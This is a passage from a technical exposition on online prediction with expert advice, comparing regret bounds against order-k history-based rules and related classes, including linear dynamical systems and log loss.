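Multiplying by $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2}$ gives the same bound as before. If eight contexts share 10,000 rounds equally, each adds at most 20.8 to the regret, for a total of at most 167. If one context takes 9,300 rounds and the other seven take 100 each, the total is at most 98. The bound $\sqrt{2^kn}$ is therefore for the worst case, in which the sequence visits all contexts equally often.

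With one common $\eta$ in all contexts, the small forecasters together are exactly the factorized forecaster. The second derivation is more flexible because any method that competes with two constants can take the place of exponential weights. Feder and colleagues use their ramp and set its width in each context by the number of visits so far, so they need to know neither $n$ nor the $n_c$ in advance. The ramp's regret over $n_c$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{n_c+1}+\tfrac12$, and Jensen's inequality gives a total of at most

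$$\sqrt{2^k(n+2^k)}+2^{k-1}.$$

The leading constant is 1 instead of 0.589. For $k=3$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 287. The only property of windows that the argument uses is that the past determines the context, so it holds for any $S$-state machine with a fixed next-state function, with $S$ in place of $2^k$. Feder and colleagues note that earlier work had extended a predictor of Blackwell's to windows, but their method is simpler and has a better constant.

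A ramp of fixed width does better than both when $n$ is known. In every context, let the forecaster announce

$$p=\frac12+\frac{x}{2a},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $x$ is again the lead of the 1s in that context. Compare it with a forecaster that always announces 1/2 and so loses exactly 1/2 per round. The ramp's advantage over that forecaster in one round is $g(x)=p-\tfrac12$ if the outcome is 1, and $-g(x)$ if it is 0. Let $G$ be the integral of $g$, so that $G(x)=x^2/(4a)$ for $|x|\le a$ and $G(x)=|x|/2-a/4$ for larger leads. Since $g$ never rises faster than $1/(2a)$, a move of $x$ by one step changes $G$ by at most the advantage in that round plus $1/(4a)$. After $n_c$ visits, the ramp's loss in the context is therefore at most

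$$\frac{n_c}{2}-G(x)+\frac{n_c}{4a}.$$

The better constant loses $n_c/2-|x|/2$, and $|x|/2-G(x)$ never exceeds $a/4$. The regret in the context is thus at most $a/4+n_c/(4a)$. Summing over the contexts gives $2^ka/4+n/(4a)$, and the choice $a=\sqrt{n/2^k}$ makes this

$$\frac12\sqrt{2^k n}.$$

This holds for every $n$ and $k$. The 2006 book by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi includes an exercise to prove that the best constant tends to $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2}\approx0.589$ for long sequences and long windows. That limit is impossible because the ramp guarantees a smaller constant, 1/2.

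### Probabilistic rules and larger alphabets

There are infinitely many order-$k$ rules that announce probabilities, but, as with the constants, they add nothing to the minimax regret under absolute loss. Take the order-1 rule that announces 0.8 after a 1 and 0.3 after a 0. One can imitate it by drawing a deterministic rule before the game:

| Prediction after a 1 | Prediction after a 0 | Probability of drawing the rule |
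|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

For binary outcomes, the loss is linear in the prediction, so the probabilistic rule's loss is a weighted average of the losses of the four deterministic rules. At least one of those four therefore has a loss no larger than the probabilistic rule's. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this for any class whose strategies are averages of $N$ given strategies, and they bound the regret against such a class by $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln N}$.

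Without this observation, one would have to approximate the infinite class by finite ones. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's general chaining method does this by combining forecasters for finer and finer approximations. For order-$k$ rules, it also gives a regret of order $\sqrt{2^kn}$, with a constant of about 1.25. The observation depends on the loss being linear and fails for log loss, where a rule that predicts 0.8 can do better than every deterministic rule.

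With $m$ possible outcomes, the forecaster announces a probability for each symbol and pays the probability that its random guess is wrong. There are $m^{m^k}$ deterministic rules, and both derivations go through with $m^k$ contexts and $m$ constants to compete with in each. The bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2}\,m^k n}.$$

The weights factorize as before. In context $c$, the forecaster gives symbol $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{\eta N(c,a)}$, so it needs $m$ counters per context. *Competing With Strategies* (Han, Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) derives a regret bound with the same dependence on $m$, $k$ and $n$ but a larger constant, using a general theory of regret against strategies that depend on the past.

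For text in 26 letters, a million rounds and a window of two letters, the bound is about 33,000 extra errors, or 3.3% of the rounds. It rises to 17% with a window of three letters and 86% with four. Guessing uniformly at random is wrong in 96% of rounds, so the guarantee for four letters is nearly worthless.

### Fair coins again

The argument that gave the exact regret against the two constant predictions also shows that no forecaster can improve on the order $\sqrt{2^kn}$. On fair coin flips, every forecaster makes $n/2$ errors on average. Each context comes up in about $n/2^k$ rounds, and by chance one outcome usually follows it more often than the other. The difference between the two counts, $|x_c|$, is typically about $\sqrt{n/2^k}$. The best rule in hindsight predicts the more frequent outcome, so in those rounds it makes $|x_c|/2$ fewer errors than random guessing would on average.

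These gains add up over the contexts, so

$$V_n\;\ge\;\frac12\sum_c\mathbb E|x_c| .$$

When the sequence is long compared with the number of contexts, each lead is approximately normal with variance $n/2^k$. The average gain is then about $0.399\sqrt{n/2^k}$ per context, or $0.399\sqrt{2^kn}$ in total. For long sequences, the minimax regret therefore lies between 0.399 and 0.5 times $\sqrt{2^kn}$.

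The table below gives the bounds for 10,000 rounds. The last column is calculated by treating the numbers of 0s and 1s after a context as independent Poisson variables, an approximation with an error well below 1% here.

| $k$ | Average visits per context | Exponential weights: regret at most | Fixed ramp: regret at most | Fair coins: minimax regret at least about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 83 | 71 | 56 |
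| 3 | 1,250 | 167 | 141 | 113 |
| 5 | 313 | 333 | 283 | 226 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 1,884 | 1,600 | 1,260 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 3,768 | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| 13 | 1.2 | 5,328 | 4,525 | 3,150 |

For $k=3$, the error rate of exponential weights is at most 1.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of the 256 rules. For $k=10$, the bound is almost 19 points. The guarantee for $k=10$ is better only if the best order-10 rule makes at least 1,717 fewer errors than the best order-3 rule, and choosing $k$ is a separate problem.

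For $k=13$ the exponential-weights bound of 5,328 is useless. A forecaster that always announces 1/2 makes 5,000 errors on average, so its regret can never exceed 5,000. The ramp's bound of 4,525 is slightly better than that but still of little use. In general, the exponential-weights bound is below $n/2$ when $2^k$ is less than about $0.72\,n$, and the ramp's bound is below $n/2$ when $2^k$ is less than $n$.

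These figures are all expected numbers of errors. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that the actual number differs from its expectation by more than $u$ with probability at most $2e^{-2u^2/n}$, so over 10,000 rounds it stays within 136 of the expectation with probability at least 95%. For windows of up to three outcomes, the forecaster's coin tosses can therefore change the number of errors by about as much as the regret.

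### The theorem of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi

The normal approximation requires $n$ to grow while $k$ stays fixed. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a lower bound for finite $n$. In their 1998 working paper it reads

$$V_n\;\ge\;\frac{K}{690}\sqrt{2^k n}\qquad\text{for all } k\ge1 \text{ and } n\ge 78{,}941\,k^2\,2^{2k},$$

where $K$ is a positive universal constant whose value they do not give. The article that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi published in the *Annals of Statistics* in December 1999 announces the same result at the level of orders of magnitude, and the particular constants above are those of the working paper.

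Their proof measures how spread out the class is. The distance between two static strategies is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their predictions, which for deterministic strategies is the square root of the number of rounds in which they disagree. If a class of static strategies contains $M$ members, any two of which are at least a distance $r$ apart, then the best of them gains at least a constant times $r\sqrt{\ln M}$ on fair coin flips, because widely separated strategies have nearly unrelated gains and the maximum of many nearly unrelated quantities is large.

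To find such a collection among the order-$k$ rules, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi write each rule as a string of $2^k$ bits, one prediction per context. Gilbert's bound, a classical result on error-correcting codes, gives $2^{2^k/3}$ strings, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of their places. On random outcomes all contexts are equally likely, so any two of these rules disagree in at least $n/4$ rounds on average. If $n\ge 2^{k+5}$, then with probability at least 1/2 every pair disagrees in more than $n/8$ rounds. So $r$ is $\sqrt{n/8}$, $\ln M$ is $(2^k\ln2)/3$, and $r\sqrt{\ln M}$ is of order $\sqrt{2^kn}$.

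The statement about separated strategies does not apply directly to order-$k$ rules, because it concerns static strategies, whose predictions do not depend on the coin flips, while an order-$k$ rule predicts from the same flips it is scored on. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi therefore let the rules predict from one series of flips and score them on a fresh, independent series. They show that this substitution raises the average gain of the best rule by at most a factor of about 29, which accounts for most of the 690.

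To establish the factor, they prove that in each context the lead $|x_c|$ is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{n/2^k}$ with probability at least 1/5. But this fact already suffices for the lower bound on its own. It implies that $\mathbb E|x_c|$ is at least $\tfrac1{20}\sqrt{n/2^k}$, and half the sum over the $2^k$ contexts is

$$V_n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{40}\sqrt{2^k n},$$

under the same condition on $n$ and without the unknown $K$. For order-$k$ rules the packing argument is a detour, because the best rule in hindsight has an explicit description. Its value lies in classes for which nobody can write down the best strategy's gain as a simple sum.

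### Short sequences

The condition on $n$ requires 315,764 rounds for $k=1$, about 45 million for $k=3$ and about 8.3 trillion for $k=10$. None of the windows in the table above satisfies it at 10,000 rounds, so the theorem leaves open whether a better forecaster could have much smaller regret on sequences of ordinary length. For shorter sequences, the only immediate lower bounds come from smaller classes contained in the order-$k$ class. For example, every order-$k$ class contains the two constant strategies, so the regret is at least $\sqrt{n/8}$, which is 35 for 10,000 rounds, but this bound does not grow with $k$.

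The condition arises because the proof needs the number of visits to a context, which is random, to lie within a fraction 1/165 of its average with high probability. Changing one outcome can change this number by as much as $k$. McDiarmid's inequality allows for the worst such change in every round, so it requires $n$ to be of order $k^2 2^{2k}$. With real coin flips, the number of visits varies far less than this worst case allows.

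Comparing the second and fourth moments of the lead avoids the problem. Let $\mu=n/2^k$ be the average number of visits to a context $c$, and let $x$ be the final lead in $c$. Draw the $k$ bits before the sequence at random as well. Each visit adds an independent $+1$ or $-1$ to the lead, so $\mathbb E x^2=\mu$. If the lead is $y$ just before a visit, that visit raises its expected fourth power by $6y^2+1$, so the fourth moment depends on how large the lead typically is at each visit.

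A visit fixes the last $k$ outcomes. The lead that had built up before them is independent of them, and its mean square is at most $\mu$. Earlier visits may also have fallen within the last $k$ rounds, but a visit $j$ rounds ago requires $j$ further outcomes to match the context, which has probability at most $2^{-j}$. The mean square of what these recent visits add to the lead is then at most 3. Together,

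$$\mathbb E x^4\;\le\;\mu\left(6\big(\sqrt\mu+\sqrt3\big)^2+1\right),$$

which is at most $46\mu^2$ if $\mu\ge1$. Hölder's inequality gives $\mathbb E|x|\ge(\mathbb E x^2)^{3/2}/(\mathbb E x^4)^{1/2}$, so the average lead is at least $\sqrt\mu/6.8$. Half the sum over all contexts yields

$$V_n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{14}\sqrt{2^k n}\qquad\text{whenever } n\ge 2^k.$$

So the order $\sqrt{2^kn}$ is correct once there is at least one round per context on average, and the huge threshold is a by-product of the original proof. The constant 1/14 is crude (the last column of the table corresponds to values between 0.35 and 0.40), but it holds without any approximation.

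It also applies when the contexts outnumber the rounds, because an order-$k$ class contains all classes with shorter windows. The longest window with at most $n$ contexts has more than $n/2$ of them, so the regret is at least $n/20$. Therefore no forecaster, however much computing power it has, can achieve vanishing regret per round when the window has length $\log_2 n$ or more.

### Between 0.399 and 0.5

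The remaining gap in the constant has to do with how contexts follow one another. An adversary who could choose each round's context as well as its outcome could stay in one context, flipping fair coins until one outcome led by $\sqrt{n/2^k}$, then do the same in the next. A lead of size $a$ takes $a^2$ flips on average, so the $n$ rounds are on average just enough for all $2^k$ contexts. The best rule gains $\tfrac12\sqrt{n/2^k}$ in each context, for a total of about $\tfrac12\sqrt{2^kn}$ when there are many contexts and many rounds in each. The ramp's constant would be the best possible against such an adversary.

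An adversary against order-$k$ rules has less freedom, because each context is made up of past outcomes. When $k = 3$, for example, the context 011 can be followed only by 110 or 111. The contexts and the permitted steps between them form a directed graph called the de Bruijn graph, in which only 000 and 111 can occur twice in a row.

Calder and Drenska (2020), in *Asymptotically optimal strategies for online prediction with history-dependent experts*, take this graph into account. They study the game against a given finite set of strategies that read the last $k$ outcomes, and derive asymptotically optimal play for both sides from an equation on the graph. In *Online Prediction With History-Dependent Experts* (2020), the state of the game consists of the current context and the regret against each strategy. For the full class of order-$k$ rules, that means 256 regrets at $k=3$ and 65,536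 at $k=4$. The ramp needs only the leads in 8 or 16 contexts, respectively, and guarantees a regret at most about 25% above the fair-coin lower bound.

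## Why window length alone does not set the regret

The regret against order-$k$ rules doubles with every two outcomes added to the window, because the class includes every assignment of predictions to the $2^k$ contexts. Many natural classes whose strategies use $k$ outcomes contain far fewer strategies. Other classes are far larger even though their strategies use only a single number.

### Weighted averages of the last k outcomes

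Take the strategies that announce

$$f_t(y^{t-1})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}q_i\,y_{t-i},\qquad q_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^k q_i=1 .$$

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi study this class under the name of autoregressive linear predictors, and prove that its minimax regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac n2\ln k}.$$

There are infinitely many such averages, but the proof needs only $k$ strategies, where the $i$-th copies the outcome from $i$ rounds ago. Every member of the class is an average of these copying strategies and, as with probabilistic order-$k$ rules, no average does better in hindsight than the best single strategy. Exponential weights over the $k$ copying strategies therefore gives the bound. The class can exploit repetition at a fixed distance, such as a pattern with period 7.

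For $k=10$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 107, while every forecaster has a regret of at least about 1,260 against the full class of order-10 rules. Even for $k=1{,}000$, the bound is only 186, which is less than the regret of at least about 226 that every forecaster has against order-5 rules.

The constant $1/\sqrt2$ cannot be improved for long sequences and long windows. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips $Z_t=\pm1$. The strategy that copies the outcome from $i$ rounds ago makes $\tfrac12\sum_t Z_tZ_{t-i}$ fewer errors than random guessing would on average. The product of two independent fair signs is also a fair sign, and the sums for different lags are uncorrelated. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that these sums, divided by $\sqrt n$, converge to $k$ independent standard normal variables. The largest of $k$ such variables averages about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ when $k$ is large, and half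 of that times $\sqrt n$ matches the upper bound. For $k=10$ the average maximum is 1.54, so the minimax regret for long sequences lies between $0.77\sqrt n$ and $1.07\sqrt n$.

The class becomes much bigger if the strategy predicts 1 when a weighted sum of the last $k$ outcomes, with any real weights, exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Different weights can now give different decisions in the same context. Still, for $k\ge2$ at most $2^{k^2}$ of the $2^{2^k}$ order-$k$ rules have this form, so the exponential weights algorithm has a regret of at most $0.589\,k\sqrt n$.

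| Class with a window of 10 outcomes | Strategies that exponential weights needs | Regret over 10,000 rounds at most |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted averages | 10 | 107 |
| Threshold rules | $2^{100}$ or fewer | 589 |
| All order-10 rules | $2^{1024}$ | 1,884 |

### Arbitrary functions of one real number

Vovk (2006), in *Competing with Markov prediction strategies*, considers a game in which the forecaster sees a signal $x_t$ before each prediction. A strategy is a function $D$ that turns the current signal alone into a prediction, so its window has length one. Suppose the signals are real numbers between 0 and 1. If they are all different, some function fits any sequence of outcomes without error. On fair coin flips the forecaster errs half the time on average, so the minimax regret over $n$ rounds is $n/2$, the worst possible value.

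A single real number can also hold the entire past. Write the latest outcome as the first binary digit, the one before it as the second, and so on:

$$x_t=0.y_{t-1}y_{t-2}y_{t-3}\dots$$

Any function of the past can then be written as a function of $x_t$, and the order-$k$ rules are the functions that use only the first $k$ digits of $x_t$.

Vovk's forecaster competes with every $D$, continuous or not, but only when $D$ is applied to a rounded signal. Let $x^{(b)}$ be $x$ cut off after $b$ binary digits. For every $D$ and every $b$, there is a number of rounds $N_{D,b}$ after which the forecaster's average loss exceeds that of $D(x_t^{(b)})$ by at most $2^{-b}$, whatever the signals and outcomes.

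1. With $b$ digits there are only $2^b$ rounded signals, so a strategy that uses the rounded signal is a table with $2^b$ entries.
2. If the entries are rational numbers, there are countably many tables for each $b$, and countably many for all $b$ together. They form one list $D_1,D_2,\dots$
3. Each table $D_j$ gets a starting weight $q_j>0$, and these weights add up to 1. In round $t$ the forecaster multiplies $q_j$ by $e^{-L_j/\sqrt t}$, where $L_j$ is the past loss of $D_j$, and announces the weighted average of the predictions. This is the Weak Aggregating Algorithm of Kalnishkan and Vyugin, a form of exponential weights that needs no advance knowledge of $n$.
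4. If losses never exceed $c$ in absolute value, the regret against $D_j$ after $n$ rounds is at most $(c^2e^c+\ln(1/q_j))\sqrt n$. Some table on the list is as close as desired to $D$ on the $2^b$ rounded signals, so the average regret against $D(x_t^{(b)})$ vanishes.

The waiting time depends on $D$ because $\ln(1/q_j)$ is larger for tables further down the list. Vovk leaves an explicit formula for the waiting time as an open problem. A formula is easy to calculate for binary outcomes and absolute loss, since tables of 0s and 1s suffice. If the $2^{2^b}$ tables with $b$ digits equally share a total weight of $2^{-b}$, then $\ln(1/q_j)=(b+2^b)\ln2$ for each of them. The guarantee then brings the average regret below 0.05 after about 43,000 rounds for $b=3$ and about 207 million for $b=10$.

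Much of this delay comes from the learning rate, which is the same for all tables. A forecaster that knew in advance that $b=10$ could run a ramp for each rounded signal and reach 0.05 after 102,400 rounds. No forecaster could reach 0.05 in fewer than about 65,000 rounds. The same waiting times hold for every $D$, but they grow with $b$, and no single waiting time works for every $b$. For any $n$, once $2^b\ge n$, $n$ signals can all differ in their first $b$ digits, and then some table makes no errors.

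The rounding limits when the guarantee applies to $D$ itself. If $D$ is continuous, its predictions for $x$ and $x^{(b)}$ are close when $b$ is large, so the guarantee carries over. It may fail to carry over if $D$ is discontinuous, as with the machine that tracks the parity of all the 1s since the start. That machine is a function of $x_t$, but on the rounded signal it gives the parity of the 1s among the last $b$ outcomes, which is a different strategy and may be useless where the original makes no errors.

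### Covering numbers

Requiring $D$ to be smooth limits the effect of old outcomes carried by the same signal. Suppose that $D$ changes by no more than its argument does, so that $|D(x)-D(x')|\le|x-x'|$. If $x_t$ encodes the past as above, the prediction of a strategy that uses $D$ can still depend on every outcome since the start, but changing the outcome of $j$ rounds ago moves that prediction by at most $2^{-j}$.

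This class is infinite, but a finite set of strategies can approximate it. An $\varepsilon$-cover is a set of strategies such that every member of the class has a counterpart in the set whose prediction differs from its own by at most $\varepsilon$ after every possible past. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest such set. Exponential weights over the cover has a regret of at most

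$$\varepsilon n+\sqrt{\frac n2\ln N(\varepsilon)} .$$

For the smooth functions, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length $\varepsilon$ and round the function values to multiples of $\varepsilon$. From one piece to the next, the rounded function moves up a step, down a step or not at all. There are roughly $3^{1/\varepsilon}/\varepsilon$ such step functions, so the logarithm of their number is of order $1/\varepsilon$. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ is of order $n^{-1/3}$, which gives a regret of order $n^{2/3}$.

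Chaining does better by using covers of all accuracies at once. It splits a strategy into a coarse approximation and a series of ever smaller corrections. The correction at accuracy $2^{-j}$ has a size of order $2^{-j}$, so a separate forecaster can learn it at full scale, and the combined forecaster shrinks that forecaster's contribution, and hence its regret, by the factor $2^{-j}$. Adding up the levels, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi obtain the bound

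$$\sqrt{2n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon .$$

For the smooth functions, the integrand grows only like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ near zero, so the integral is finite and the regret is of order $\sqrt n$, as it is against two constants.

### Closeness along histories

A cover of this kind can still be far too large, because it must approximate each strategy after every possible past, including pasts that cannot occur in the same sequence. For each of the $2^n-1$ strings of fewer than $n$ outcomes, take the strategy that predicts 1 if the past is exactly that string and 0 otherwise. Any two of these strategies differ by 1 after some past, so a cover with accuracy below 1/2 needs at least $2^n-1$ members, and the resulting regret bound of $0.589\,n$ is useless. Yet a forecaster that always predicts 0 has a regret of at most 1, because on any one sequence each strategy predicts 1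 in at most one round.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound for a single level of accuracy also holds with differences added up along each sequence, but their chaining argument needs closeness after every past. They remarked that they had no description of the minimax regret by a random process for strategies that depend on the past. Han and colleagues address this with the sequential Rademacher complexity. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent fair signs, $+1$ or $-1$. For binary outcomes and absolute loss, the complexity of a class $\mathcal F$ is

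$$\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F)=\sup_{h}\;\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t\,f_t(h_1,\dots,h_{t-1}) .$$

Here $h$ is an adversary's plan for the history given to the strategies. The outcome $h_s$ may depend on the signs up to round $s$, but not on later ones. The inner supremum is taken after the last flip, so it selects the strategy whose predictions happened to be high when the sign was $+1$ and low when it was $-1$. Any one strategy, fixed in advance, has an average correlation of zero with the signs. A large complexity therefore means that the class produces many different patterns along the same history, so that one of them fits the signs by luck.

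The main theorem of Han and colleagues is

$$V_n(\mathcal F)\le 2\,\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F).$$

For other losses, the sum uses the loss of each prediction instead of the prediction itself, and the adversary also plans the outcomes used to score the strategies. The fair-coin lower bound used for order-$k$ rules is the same expectation under one particular plan, in which the history consists of the flips themselves. The minimax regret therefore lies between the expectation under that plan and twice the expectation under the worst plan.

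For order-$k$ rules, let $S_c$ be the sum of the signs in the rounds with context $c$. The best rule predicts 1 where $S_c$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, so its average correlation is $\tfrac12\sum_c\mathbb E|S_c|$. This is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{2^kn}$ for every plan. The theorem then gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{2^kn}$. This is twice the regret that the fixed ramp guarantees, entirely because of the factor 2 in the theorem.

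Covering numbers still help bound the complexity, but the cover only has to approximate each strategy well along the history. Han and colleagues fix a plan $h$ and require that, for each strategy and each sequence of flips, some member of the cover is close to the strategy on average over the rounds of that path. This member can differ from path to path. Chaining with these covers again gives an integral bound.

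### Linear rules over a window and over the whole past

Han and colleagues apply the theorem to linear rules whose $k$ coefficients have squares that add up to at most 1, with outcomes in $[-1,1]$ and a loss equal to the prediction times the outcome. The correlation with the signs is then the inner product of the coefficient vector with a vector of $k$ random sums. Each sum has a mean square of at most $n$, so the vector's average length is at most $\sqrt{kn}$, and the regret is of this order. Gradient descent achieves the rate. Compared with the weighted averages, the constraint on the coefficients has changed and $k$ has replaced $\ln k$. (All $k$ coefficients may now equal $1/\sqrt k$, which allows predictions as large as $\sqrt k$.)

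If the window is the whole past, then $k=n$ and the bound $\sqrt{kn}$ is useless. Han and colleagues obtain a regret of order $\sqrt n$ for the rules

$$f_t=\sum_{s<t}\theta_s\,y_s,\qquad \sum_s|\theta_s|\le1,$$

where outcomes are $+1$ or $-1$ and a prediction of 0 stands for a fair guess. The extreme members of this class have a single coefficient of $+1$ or $-1$. Such a strategy guesses until round $s$ and from then on always predicts $y_s$, or always its opposite. Its correlation with the flips is, up to sign, the sum of all signs after round $s$. These sums, for all $s$, are the positions of one random walk read backwards from the end, and the greatest distance of such a walk from its start averages about $1.25\sqrt n$. Measured in errors, the theorem bounds the regret by about 125 over 10,000 rounds. Counting the $2n$ extreme strategies would give $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln(2n)}$, or 223. Han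 and colleagues also construct a forecaster with regret of order $\sqrt n$ that needs only a constant amount of computation per round.

Han and colleagues attach each coefficient to a fixed position in the sequence. They introduce this as a re-indexing of the finite-window rules, but it changes the class. If $\theta_i$ instead applies to the outcome of $i$ rounds ago, the extreme members are the copying strategies and their opposites. This second class contains the weighted averages over every fixed window. The constant in the regret against windows of length $k$ is $\sqrt{(\ln k)/2}$, which grows without limit as $k$ does, so a regret of order $\sqrt n$ against the whole class is impossible. Exponential weights still guarantees a regret of at most $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln(2n)}$.

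Both classes use the whole past and have about $2n$ extreme members. But two strategies that settle on the same constant at slightly different times agree in almost every round, while two that copy past outcomes at different lags agree in only about half the rounds when the outcomes are fair coin flips.

Strategies can also use a summary of the whole past. Han and colleagues consider forecasts of the form $(\text{ones}+\alpha-1)/(t+\alpha+\beta-3)$, which are Bayesian estimates of a coin's bias with different prior parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\beta$ is bounded, the regret against all of these forecasts together is of order $\sqrt n$.

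### Linear dynamical systems

Control theory supplies another family of predictors with unlimited memory. A linear dynamical system has a hidden state $s_t$, a vector with $d$ coordinates, and evolves as

$$s_t=As_{t-1}+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Cs_t,$$

where $u_t$ is an observed input and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are unknown matrices. The input of $j$ rounds ago affects the output through $A^j$. If $A$ has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1, that effect never dies out (the system is then called marginally stable, provided no eigenvalue is larger and outputs do not explode), so no fixed window of inputs is enough. Classical methods use about $d$ past outputs. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the position of the eigenvalues can matter more than either $d$ or the length of the memory.

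Most of these results assume such a system generates the data, so they bound the forecaster's total loss and are not guarantees for individual sequences. Most also use squared error, for which logarithmic rates are possible.

Marsden and Hazan (2025), in *Universal Sequence Preconditioning*, gave the first vanishing average loss that does not depend on $d$, up to logarithmic factors, for marginally stable systems with asymmetric $A$. They predict the combination $y_t+c_1y_{t-1}+\dots+c_ky_{t-k}$, in which the inputs from more than $k$ rounds ago act through the matrix $p(A)$, where

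$$p(z)=z^k+c_1z^{k-1}+\dots+c_k .$$

If the $c_i$ are the coefficients of a Chebyshev polynomial, $|p(z)|$ is at most $2^{-(k-1)}$ for all $z$ between $-1$ and 1. A window of order $\log n$ then makes the influence of the older inputs negligible, even though each of them may still affect $y_t$ strongly. This requires the eigenvalues to be almost real. The average absolute error falls like $n^{-2/13}$, up to logarithmic factors.

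That rate is slow because the polynomial's coefficients grow exponentially with $k$, and the regret of gradient descent grows in proportion to their size. Marsden and Hazan (2026), in *The Power of Second Order Methods for Sequence Preconditioning*, instead use the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, a form of online least squares whose regret grows with the number of coefficients but only logarithmically with their size. For real eigenvalues, this reduces the total squared error from order $n^{11/13}$ to order $\log^2 n$. If the eigenvalues may lie anywhere in the unit disk except within an angle $\delta$ of the negative real axis, the error is of order $\delta^{-4}\log^2 n$.

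Without any restriction on the eigenvalues, no bound can be independent of $d$. A system can store $d$ arbitrary numbers and output them in a repeating cycle. Its eigenvalues are the $d$-th roots of unity, which are spread around the whole unit circle, and a forecaster must see all $d$ numbers before it can predict them. This example requires a memory of order $1/\delta$, so the best dependence on $\delta$ remains open.

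Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan (2026), in *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, count the difficult eigenvalues instead of excluding them. Let $r$ be the number that are complex and slow to decay, lie outside the stable range, or belong to a part of $A$ that cannot be diagonalized. If the inputs keep the outputs bounded, the average squared error is of order

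$$\frac{r^2\log^3 r\,\log^3 n}{n},$$

and the forecaster learns about $r$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Predictors that combine fewer than $r$ fixed filters with bounded coefficients cannot achieve vanishing average error on all such systems. In a simulated system with $d=503$ and $r=3$, they gave several methods 16 parameters each. The normalized error of their forecaster was at most $1.7\times10^{-8}$ in all five runs. A purely autoregressive predictor never got below $1.7\times10^{-5}$, and a window of the last 16 inputs never got below 0.37.

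A similar count appears for nonlinear systems. Dogariu, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2025), in *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics*, approximate a nonlinear system by a very large linear one. Their bound depends on how complex a linear observer of that system must be, not on the number of hidden dimensions. With $r$ marginally stable complex eigenvalues that are well separated and observable, the total squared error is of order $r^3$, up to logarithmic factors.

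*Online Nonstochastic Prediction* (Pai and Zheng, 2026) gives the result closest to regret for individual sequences. A linear system still generates the outputs, but an adversary chooses bounded disturbances in every round. The comparison class is the Luenberger predictors, which keep an estimate of the hidden state and correct it after each round by a fixed multiple of the last prediction error. Such a predictor uses the whole past, but with geometrically decaying coefficients, so a window of order $\log n$ reproduces it almost exactly. The regret against the best such predictor in hindsight is polylogarithmic in $n$ if the forecaster knows the system, or if the system is unknown but $A$ can be diagonalized with real eigenvalues. The unknown case is open for complex eigenvalues on the unit circle.

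Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, assigns a separate price to each lag. The inputs are fair coin flips, and the log-odds of each binary outcome are a weighted sum of all past inputs. The weight at lag $j$ is unknown but at most $r_j$ in absolute value, and the $r_j$ have a finite sum. The benchmark is the true source, and the expected excess log loss that a forecaster can guarantee is at most

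$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln\!\big(1+(n-j+1)\,r_j^2\big).$$

Aggarwal proves a lower bound of the same order when the sum of the $r_j$ is bounded. With $k$ nonzero bounds, the regret is close to $\tfrac k2\ln n$, the usual regret for learning $k$ parameters, but only for very long sequences. Over 10,000 rounds, a hundred lags with weights of at most 0.01 add at most 35 nats of regret, whereas $\tfrac k2\ln n$ would be about 460. If $r_j=2^{-j}$, the total for all the infinitely many lags is less than 14 nats. If the bounds decay more slowly, as $r_j=j^{-s}$ for some $s>1$, the regret grows like $n^{1/(2s)}$.

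## How the loss function and the data change the rate

The regret against order-$k$ rules grows like $\sqrt{2^kn}$ when the loss is linear in the prediction and the outcomes after each context stay nearly balanced. With a curved loss, the regret grows only like $\ln n$. If the outcomes come from a Markov chain in which one outcome is clearly more likely after each context, the regret can stay bounded even under absolute loss.

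### Log loss as code length

Log loss charges a forecaster $-\ln p$ if it gave probability $p$ to the outcome that occurred. The product of its successive probabilities is the probability $p(y^n)$ that it gave to the whole sequence, so its total loss is $-\ln p(y^n)$. The regret against a class $\mathcal F$ is therefore

$$\ln\frac{\max_{f\in\mathcal F}f(y^n)}{p(y^n)} .$$

With logarithms to base 2, the total logarithmic loss is a code length. Arithmetic coding turns any forecaster into a compressor that needs at most about two bits more than $-\log_2 p(y^n)$ for the whole sequence. Conversely, every uniquely decodable code defines a probability distribution (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2001, *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*). Regret is therefore the number of extra bits used compared with the best code in the class. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which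 is about 1.44 bits.

Under log loss, the rule "always 0" has infinite loss as soon as a 1 occurs, so deterministic rules are useless for comparison. The benchmark consists entirely of probabilistic rules, which do not improve the benchmark under absolute loss. An order-$k$ rule is a table of $2^k$ probabilities, one for each context.

### Adding one half to each count

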